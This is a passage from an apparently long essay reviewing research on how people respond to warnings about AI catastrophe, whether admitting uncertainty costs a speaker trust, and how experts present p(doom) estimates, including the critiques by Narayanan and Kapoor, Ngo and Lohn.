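| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
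| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 remained clearly significant. The −0.42, the only figure that supports the critics, fell just short. That effect did not reappear in the third and largest study, so the evidence is against a strong distraction effect.

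Reading the headlines had a modest effect on beliefs about existential harm. The effect was 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's length. When the third study asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the length, and was not significant after the adjustment. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely it was that AI would cause an outcome "or be capable of causing" it. After reading the headlines, someone might accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but still doubt that it will.

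People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes this as greater worry about present risks. The ratings measure beliefs, not worry, so that description goes a little beyond them.

Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about as high as that of immediate harms. Taken literally, the ratings mean that participants thought losing control of the future would matter about as much as misinformation or lost jobs. But they may have used the top of the scale for anything serious, which left no room to rate something far worse any higher. If so, such a scale could not show whether an argument changed how bad people thought the worst outcome would be.

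Each person took part in only one of the studies, so the results do not show how long the effect lasts. They also concern the public rather than institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction might still draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms, even if ordinary people still care about those harms.

### Changing beliefs and prompting action

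Arguments that change people's beliefs do not necessarily have the same effect on what they want done. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment Johanna ran for her master's degree at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read either nothing or one of three articles on catastrophic risks from AI. One article focused on the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

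The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. That support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance.

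Johanna found that readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, which may explain why they supported it despite being less afraid. People in the European focus groups on GM crops showed a similar interest in control. But Johanna used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the result. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

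The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, looked at action more directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a politician. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest, so they saw each message three or four times on average.

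Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth out of six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their survey measured only how well messages mobilised people relative to one another. Suppose three messages made people 12, 10 and 8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. The third would rank last even though it worked. The survey also did not measure what people believed before or after reading, so it does not conflict with the studies in which warnings about extinction raised estimates of the danger. In The Argument's poll, too, most voters who called extinction likely did not treat AI as a priority.

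Three messages are also a small sample of everything a campaigner could say on a theme. One message, about a chatbot that made someone doubt reality, lowered the average score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, the middle of the scale. One poorly chosen sentence about extinction might have had a similar effect. The order of topics could also matter. In focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious found that men and women of both ideologies responded well to a narrative that started with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and ended with catastrophe.

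Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological explanations for the low score, including that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people the two-way argument. General searches for experiments on persuasion about AI risk found none that did, though someone may have run one under a different name. The best available evidence therefore concerns arguments that AI is dangerous for a specific reason, and it is of little help in predicting how people respond when the reason given is that nobody knows.

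A suitable experiment could have four steps:

1. Several weeks beforehand, participants estimate the chance of human extinction from AI and explain their answer. They also say whether they think anyone can predict the effects of advanced AI.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person one of four texts of equal length, all from the same fictional expert. One covers the history of computing. The second argues that nobody can predict AI, so there is no reason to expect disaster. The third gives the two-way argument, and the fourth describes a specific danger such as an engineered disease.
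3. Participants estimate the chance again, as a percentage and as odds, and report how worried they are, how far they trust the expert and which policies they support.
4. They answer the same questions a month later, to show whether any effect has lasted.

People who read the two-way argument should give lower estimates than those who read about the history of computing if uncertainty reassures them, and higher estimates if it alarms them. If trust matters more than either reaction, the estimates should differ little, because the expert and the companies are the same in every text.

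The explanations from the first step would help interpret the result. If the argument changed the estimates of people who had said 1% because nobody can predict AI, but not of those who think the technology is close to its limits, it would be correcting the safe uncertainty fallacy rather than frightening everyone. The researchers could check this with an unrelated case, such as Alexander's alien starship.

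People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, whatever they read in between, because the first answer was partly due to chance. Without a group that read the neutral history text, researchers could also mistake this shift for an effect of the argument.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

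n = 15.7 × (σ / d)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If σ is 25 points, a plausible figure for estimates as scattered as these, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 390 people per group. Detecting one of 1.3 points, the average rise in the AI Impacts poll, takes about 5,800.

Adjusting for each person's earlier estimate reduces that number. If the earlier and later estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the number is multiplied by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which brings it to about 2,100 per group. Four groups would then need about 8,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

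## Whether admitting ignorance costs a speaker trust

Listeners may think less of an expert who admits a limit to their own knowledge by saying that nobody can predict AI. Persuasion researchers have found a "confidence heuristic", in which people who sound sure of themselves are usually the most convincing. But *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, by one of the researchers behind a study of climate forecasts, notes that few people expect a weather forecast to be exactly right. An expert who claims to know precisely what will happen in a hundred years could seem less believable than one who admits some doubt.

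### Sea levels and storm surges

In 2013, the psychologist Lauren Howe and four colleagues tested these possibilities by surveying a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. They published the results in 2019. Each person read one of six messages, all of which gave scientists' best estimate that the oceans would rise by about 4 feet over the next century. Some messages added a worst case of 7 feet, and others added both that and a best case of 1 foot. Giesbrecht describes the wording in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*.

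Half of the participants also read that global warming would make storms more intense, and that the sea could surge as high as 20 feet and suddenly flood cities, which could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways.

*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News) gives the main results as changes in the share of people who reported high trust in scientists. The figures in the last row compare each group with people who read only the best estimate.

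| Forecast | On its own | With the storm passage |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 feet | (Baseline) | Passage made no difference |
| About 4 feet, at most 7 | No increase | Passage made no difference |
| About 4 feet, at least 1 and at most 7 | +7.9 points | −4.9 points |

Giving both a best and a worst case made the scientists more credible, but adding the storm passage removed the benefit. People's acceptance of the forecast followed the same pattern, and the results did not depend on education or party. Those who read the full range without the storm passage also thought sea-level rise was a more serious problem than those who read only the estimate, even though the range included a rise of only a foot. This suggests that people do not always focus on the comforting end of a range.

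If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 196 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 10 points between two of them. The 12.8-point gap between the two groups in the last row is larger than that, but the 4.9-point fall probably is not. It is therefore safer to conclude that the storm passage cancelled the gain than that it left the scientists worse off than if they had admitted nothing.

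The storm passage is a poor test of whether speakers should admit to irreducible uncertainty, although the study is often cited as evidence that they should not. Besides admitting ignorance, the passage described a frightening disaster. It mentioned a 20-foot surge to people who had just read that the sea would rise by 7 feet at most, which may have made the range look less reliable. Admitting ignorance also cannot fully explain the harm, since the same passage did none after the other two forecasts.

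For arguments about AI, the more important limit is that the storm passage mentioned only the possibility that things could get worse in unpredictable ways, not that they could turn out much better. Howe and her colleagues never tested uncertainty that is both unbounded and two-way, the kind the two-way argument relies on.

Howe suggested that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with uncertainty that nobody can quantify. This may gain trust, but it can conflict with honesty. *How should we communicate sea level rise uncertainty in assessment reports?*, published on a US government climate site, describes sea-level forecasts as containing ambiguity, which arises when scientists do not know, or cannot agree on, important relationships in the system. A speaker who gives the range but leaves out this ambiguity may deserve less trust, even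 if the audience trusts them more.

### Trust in a number and trust in its source

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people. The experiments concerned present facts rather than forecasts, but some participants read a statement admitting that the true figure could be higher or lower, without saying by how much.

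In the first experiment, 1,122 people read an official estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people around an estimate of 1,484,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

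| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal admission | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change trust in the number or in the writers. The verbal admission lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

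Later experiments varied the wording and the subject. The researchers combined the four online experiments and measured each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The verbal admission lowered trust in the number (*d* = −0.55) more than trust in the source (*d* = −0.21). If one person were picked at random from the group that read the admission and another from the group that read the estimate alone, the second would trust the number more about 65% of the time and the source more about 56% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the admission had no effect. For ranges, *d* was only −0.15 for the number and −0.03 for the source.

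Someone who had assumed that officials could count the unemployed exactly is right to trust the figure a little less after learning that they can't. It would be harder to justify trusting the officials less because they admitted it. An honest speaker should therefore worry more about the small loss of trust in the source, though this loss did not appear in every experiment.

The researchers suggest that a range is precise enough to stop people from taking the admission as a sign of incompetence. But the verbal admission made the numbers seem much more uncertain than the range did, so people may have reacted to how much doubt they perceived rather than to the lack of figures. Yet in the second experiment, doubling the width of the range, or changing "somewhat" to "a lot", did not make the estimate seem significantly more uncertain.

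The last experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered questions about it. Some versions of the article gave the rate as 3.9%, and one gave it as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The respondents were self-selected, mostly men and mostly graduates, and already thought highly of the statisticians.

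People may be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future, since nobody can look it up. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments run during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the first, 10,519 people in 12 countries received an estimate of how many infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. In the second, 2,309 people in the UK received a figure for either current or future deaths. Giving a numerical range did very little harm to trust in either experiment, even when the figure was a projection. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could lower trust in both the figure and its source.

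### Evidence that people want to hear

The average change in trust can hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that people lose trust in a speaker who casts doubt on something they believe and gain trust in one who casts doubt on something they reject.

In the first experiment, 601 Americans rated how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were. They then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that there was no link. Half of the messages said the evidence was uncertain and explained why. The second experiment used the same design with 1,001 Americans and messages about whether hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States since 1900.

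In both experiments, as predicted, people's trust in the message depended less on their earlier beliefs when the message admitted uncertainty. In the hurricane experiment, when the message admitted no uncertainty, people trusted it about 0.50 standard deviations more for each standard deviation by which it was closer to their earlier beliefs. When it admitted uncertainty, the difference was only about 0.10, so people who disagreed about extreme weather trusted it almost equally.

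The pattern held for both versions of the hurricane evidence. For vaccines, it was clear only among people who had read that there was no link, possibly because the experiment was too small to detect it in each half separately. The pattern also conflicts with one of the earlier British experiments, in which people's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. Dries and her colleagues suggest that those figures were not controversial enough to produce the pattern.

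A speaker can also lose some of an audience's trust and still change its mind. People who read that hurricanes had become more frequent were less likely to believe it if the message admitted uncertainty, whatever they had thought before. This included people who already believed that extreme weather had increased, even though they rated the uncertain message less trustworthy.

If the same happens with AI, a scientist who warns of catastrophe but adds that the evidence is uncertain should gain credibility with sceptics and lose some with people who are already worried. The opposite should happen to a scientist who says that AI is probably safe and adds the same caveat. The prediction is less clear for someone who argues from ignorance alone, because "nobody knows what AI will do" contains no finding for listeners to welcome or reject, unless they hear it as support for one side.

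### After a forecast misses

Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, before anyone could find out whether the speaker was right. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper, included a forecast that failed. It compared a single predicted path for inflation with a fan chart, which surrounds the path with shaded bands showing where inflation has a 70% or 90% chance of ending up.

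The 1,600 British participants earned money for accurate predictions about an imaginary economy. They saw 12 years of its history, predicted inflation for the next few years, and revised their predictions after seeing the central bank's forecast. The researchers then revealed the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast by a random amount, and participants revised again. Finally, the bank updated its forecast, and participants could revise their predictions one last time.

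At first, 65% of predictions for the most distant year were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast. The share rose to 90% after people saw the bank's forecast and fell back to 65% after that forecast missed. It rose to only 84% after the bank updated its forecast, so one miss seems to have reduced the bank's influence.

Before the bank's forecast missed, people who saw a fan chart followed the bank slightly less closely than those who saw a single path, by about 0.03 percentage points. After a large miss in which inflation rose further from the bank's longer-term forecast, they followed it more closely, by about 0.25 points. McMahon and colleagues compare using a fan chart to buying an insurance policy, because the forecaster accepts a small loss of influence now to avoid a larger one later.

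The fan chart's benefit was limited, however. It made no reliable difference on average across all misses, including those that took inflation towards the longer-term forecast. It also made no reliable difference after the bank's update, although the paper concludes that the benefit lasted. The experiment also measured how closely people followed the bank, not whether they trusted it, and someone paid for accuracy might copy a forecast from an institution they dislike.

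Studies of health advice give some support to the idea that admitting uncertainty early protects trust if the advice later changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious statement from a health authority that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the finding later changed, the authority kept more trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. A trial of announcements about Covid-19 vaccines, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, likewise found that unwarranted certainty could help at first and do damage later. The announcement that admitted uncertainty gave a range, included an explanation and used different wording, so the trial cannot show which of these mattered.

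McMahon and colleagues also found that people can infer low uncertainty when a forecast leaves uncertainty out. In a separate test with 300 members of the public, about half thought that a single predicted path showed little uncertainty, although it contained no information about uncertainty. People could misread a p(doom) given only as 10% in the same way.

### Measurement, disagreement and ignorance

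Across the field, admitting uncertainty seems to make little difference to trust in the speaker. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect; 23 of the studies had found none individually. However, the field has weaknesses. Some studies compared an uncertain message with one that claimed certainty, and others with one that did not mention the subject. Most of the speakers were also fictitious, so participants had no earlier experience of them.

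The studies conflict partly because "uncertainty" covers very different messages. These invented statements about AI all express doubt:

| What is uncertain | What a speaker might say |
|---|---|
| A measurement | "The system made a dangerous error in 4% of tests, and the true rate is between 3% and 5%." |
| Which experts are right | "Half of the experts we asked expect a catastrophe, and half do not." |
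| What could happen at all | "Nobody knows what a more capable system will do." |

A statement about the uncertainty in a measurement shows that somebody has checked the figure and knows roughly how wrong it could be. In the British experiments, such statements barely reduced trust in the source.

Disagreement among experts tends to reduce trust in a speaker more than shared uncertainty does. In an experiment described in the 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, people read about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. They found the source less credible when half of the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Both versions leave the question open, but the first also suggests that half of the experts are wrong. The review also describes an exception, a study of medical news in which people expressed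 more trust when the doubts came from researchers who had not taken part in the work.

The evidence on plain ignorance is the most mixed. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while disagreement lowered it (*d* = −0.12). The first result seems to contradict the British experiments, in which a vague admission lowered trust in the source. Both effects in the meta-analysis are small, however, and the wording of an admission may matter as much as its category.

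Kerr and colleagues mention two examples in which admitting uncertainty affected trust differently. Trust fell when a speaker said of a flu vaccine that "we are not exactly sure" how effective it would be, but not when a report on the British economy warned that an estimate would probably change as more information became available. The second statement gives a reason for the doubt and implies that somebody is working to reduce it, which may explain the difference. The subjects and speakers also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

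People may judge a speaker's character separately from specific gaps in the speaker's knowledge. Koetke (2024) found that people trusted scientists more, and were more inclined to believe their research, when the scientists were described as intellectually humble. A reputation for admitting mistakes could therefore help a speaker even if individual admissions don't help.

### Forecasts with no agreed range

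The usual advice is to give a range, but a speaker needs some basis for choosing one. Economists can use past forecasting errors. Nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes, and a range wide enough to include every published p(doom) would give listeners almost no information.

A range for p(doom) would also be much wider than the ranges in these experiments. One of the widest put a fall in British unemployment at between 17,000 and 215,000 people, so the top figure was about 13 times the bottom one. Presenting this range with an estimate of 116,000 did not significantly reduce trust in the number. A p(doom) range of 1% to 50% leaves out many published values, and its top figure is still 50 times its bottom one.

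An expert could instead give a personal range, such as 5% to 20%. The ranges in the experiments came from scientists or official figures, so we do not know whether people would find one person's range as credible. If they then hear another expert say "less than 1%", the two precise claims will contradict each other, and disagreement among experts tends to hurt credibility more than an admission of uncertainty does.

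The results on verbal admissions apply more directly to someone who says that nobody knows. They suggest that such a speaker would lose a little trust, though perhaps less than in the British experiments, where the largest loss was in trust in the number. A speaker who offers no p(doom) has no number for people to distrust. People also have less reason to expect an exact answer about advanced AI than about last year's unemployment. According to the vaccine trial's report, people may not mind hearing about uncertainty when the situation is obviously uncertain, but this needs more research. This fits the European focus groups on GM crops, whose participants distrusted officials who denied uncertainty.

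The Bank of England's findings apply best to AI forecasts that people can check. A researcher who predicts that AI systems will pass a certain test by next year could be publicly proven wrong, and might keep more influence by giving a range of dates. People can't check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in the same way, because no one would be alive if it came true, and humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against a forecaster who put the risk at 10%.

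Most of these studies also concerned speakers, such as oceanographers and statisticians, who had not created the thing they were uncertain about. An AI developer that says nobody knows what its next system will do is describing its own product, and listeners could reasonably ask why it is building the system. According to research summarised in *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper on personalised nutrition, admitting uncertainty where trust is already low may look like a lack of accountability, but people are more likely to mistrust denials of uncertainty and claims of absolute safety. An AI company with a poor reputation may therefore lose trust by admitting ignorance, but less than it would lose by denying it.

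## How communicators present uncertain AI risks

People who speak publicly about an AI catastrophe have to decide how to handle the missing evidence. Some give a probability, and others try to separate what they know from what they don't. Some describe scenarios, some predict the outcome without claiming to know how it will happen, and some compare AI to an unsafe vehicle. Critics of these approaches often talk about harms that have already happened.

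### A single probability

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, supported him on X and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Journalists soon altered the figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), both moved the deadline to 2030. L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, from a French-language newspaper in Canada, attributed the 10% to Coxon. The new deadline makes a large difference. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would imply a risk by the start of 2030 of

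1 − 0.9^(3.3/10) ≈ 3.4%

so "10% by 2030" roughly triples the near-term danger. (Hubinger did not say how the risk was spread over the decade, so 3.4% is not his estimate either.)

Other well-known estimates are just as easy to misread. Shendruk lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei and more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, gave 10–20% in August 2026. He also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess", but a listener could easily remember his number and forget that warning.

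A p(doom) estimate depends heavily on what the speaker means by "doom". In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the host of an AI podcast puts his p(doom) at "literally zero", even though he sees a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050.

The argument for putting numbers on AI risks is that vague warnings can never be proved wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts who made vague forecasts such as "the economy may soon be facing a currency crisis". Tetlock made them define the event and set a deadline, then waited to see who was right. According to an automatic summary, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a 2024 post by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the same argument about AI and adds that probabilities can complement scenarios and verbal predictions.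 But Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will die.

### The case against using p(doom) in policy

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for extinction from AI.

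Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried to estimate AI risk in the same way, by comparing AI to past cases: animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity even though nobody has seen it happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Researchers have no comparable model of how AI and its regulation will develop.

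**Judgment.** A forecaster can still ask people to trust an estimate because of a good record on other questions. To show why this fails for rare events, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. On a common scoring rule, their average scores differ by roughly 0.01², or 0.0001, while the random error in an average over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N). The error equals the difference at

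N = 0.1 / 0.0001² = 10 million

and a judge who wanted to be 95% sure which forecaster was better would need something like a hundred million forecasts.

This argument works best against estimates of around 1%, because a forecaster who habitually said 30% for events that almost never happen would soon have a poor record on ordinary questions. Against Hendrycks's 80%, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other point, that skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to AI.

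Tetlock is now involved in a project that partly addresses this, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. According to Harford, it has AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths upwards, because people can check predictions about the smaller ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Small asteroids are informative about large ones because the same physics applies to both, but nobody knows whether extinction would have similar causes to small AI accidents, so those accidents may be less informative.

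Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on government. They think a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They also think officials misread risk estimates. Experts express a vague fear as a number, and officials turn it back into a vague feeling, which may differ from what the experts felt. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, regarded her own p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor think that label would fit a number about a thousand times smaller.

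In 2026 the pair republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. A new preface makes clear that they object to forecasts of existential risk, not to forecasting in general. (Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.)

A reader of the original essay replied with a version of the two-way argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a prediction about something they call unpredictable. They had also recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why those policies would not also help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in their essay by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. But that is a political principle, and someone who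 thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else would place the burden on the companies.

Rough numbers may also be good enough for some decisions. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for much the same policies. That is plausible for those two figures, but less so if the real dispute is between 2% and one in a million.

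Estimates of risk, whether high or low, can also mislead people who don't know what precautions the forecaster has assumed. An astronomer who was sure of deflecting an asteroid could put the chance of an impact at 0%, and a careless listener might decide that nobody needed to deflect it. Astronomers can avoid this by estimating the danger if people do nothing. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no clear "do nothing" case, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of normal product development. Someone who hears "5%" therefore can't tell how much regulation the forecaster has assumed, and could wrongly use the low figure as an argument against regulation.

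### Why the same number sounds different

People often reject a p(doom) before hearing the reasons for it. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo attributes many of these rejections to two unspoken conventions. Speakers following what he calls inside-view norms report what their own model of the world implies, while those following Knightian norms first adjust for flaws and gaps in their model that they cannot identify.

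His example is a person who cannot imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate. That person would put the chance of cooperation near zero under the first convention, but 10%, 20% or 30% would be reasonable under the second, because people are bad at imagining such things. For example, someone who wondered 200 years ago which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 would not have thought of computer science.

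Ngo then imagines a speaker who puts the risk from AI at 90%. The listener assumes the figure already allows for unknown unknowns, and objects that nobody can predict the future so well. Both become frustrated and never discuss why the speaker sees so few ways to survive. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author.

Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two conventions can be. Let m be the chance that the speaker's model is sound, and f the estimate that the speaker would fall back on if it were not. The adjusted figure is

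m × 90% + (1 − m) × f

| Chance that the model is sound | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 54% | 74% |
| 20% | 19% | 58% |

All six figures are based on the same reasons for expecting disaster. The right-hand column also illustrates a commenter's reply to Ngo, that doubting a pessimistic model substantially lowers p(doom) only if the fallback estimate is low.

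Ngo suggests that the clearest way to report such a belief would be "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". He admits that people, himself included, often drop the last part and add it to "false". Suppose someone's view that AI will cause a catastrophe is 30% true, 20% false and 50% Knightian uncertainty. They will report 30% if they think the burden of proof is on those who warn of danger, and 80% if they think it is on the developers. Counting all the uncertainty as danger is no better than counting it all as safe, which is the safe uncertainty fallacy.

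He advises speakers to describe the model instead of giving a bare number. Saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" lets listeners make their own allowance for ignorance. If speakers do give a number, he wants them to add that people who allow more for unknown unknowns would give a different one.

One reaction to the September warnings resembles Ngo's dialogue. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, a writer at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, dismissed the insiders' probabilities as spitballing by people with no framework for producing them. But the writer took seriously the less numerical claim that developers are quickly advancing a technology that often does things they did not intend. This is only one reader's reaction, but it is what Ngo would predict.

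But rewording a claim may not settle much. Another commenter argued that Cowen rejects Yudkowsky's whole way of reasoning about a new technology, and so would disagree with him whether the claim was "over 90%" or "at least 10%". Ngo replied that such disagreements are real but may matter little once people discuss the details of AI.

### Belief and plausibility

A range such as Amodei's 10–25% shows that the speaker has doubts, but not whether they come from chance or ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes that experts give a fuller answer by reporting separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

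He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. They are about to roll it, and three similar questions have different answers:

| Question | Name | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure can I be of a star? | Belief | 1/6 | Only one side certainly has a star |
| How far is a star possible? | Plausibility | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly do not |
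| How likely is a star? | Probability | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. If someone revealed those sides, belief and plausibility would both equal the probability.

For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability from the evidence for and against, and leaves the ignorance out:

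p = C / (C + N)

Two very different experts can then both say "25%":

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nearly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert is like someone who has seen all four sides of a four-sided die and found one star. The second is like someone who has seen only four sides of a thousand-sided die and also found one star. A government that heard only "25%" could not tell the two experts' estimates apart, though it would have good reason to fund more research in the second case and much less in the first.

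The same method can show where two groups disagree. In a study that Lohn cites, sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe (C = 0.0005) if N was 0.4995 for the sceptics and 0.0015 for the concerned group. Their disagreement would then be about the evidence for safety. Lohn does not claim that the groups held these beliefs, because nobody asked them.

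His formula gives odd results when evidence is scarce. A person who had seen only one side of the thousand-sided die, and found a star on it, would have to put the probability of a star at 0.001 / (0.001 + 0), or 100%. Dividing the unknown probability evenly between star and no star avoids this, but it turns the nearly ignorant expert's 25% into about 50%. The result therefore depends heavily on the convention used for what nobody has seen.

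Combining experts causes further trouble. Suppose that one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%. If everything else is ignorance, their combined belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32

because each of them adds some evidence of danger and neither has any evidence of safety. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief is only 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be no better at estimating the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities.

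The die example makes ignorance look easier to measure than it is, because everyone knows how many sides a die has. An AI expert must estimate what share of the relevant information is missing without knowing how much there is, as with the sealed urn. Members of the public face the simpler problem of understanding the resulting figure. Someone who hears that the plausibility of extinction is 0.997 could easily think extinction is almost certain, when the figure means that hardly any evidence rules it out. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures could alarm policymakers into stronger action.

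### Scenarios and gaps in the evidence

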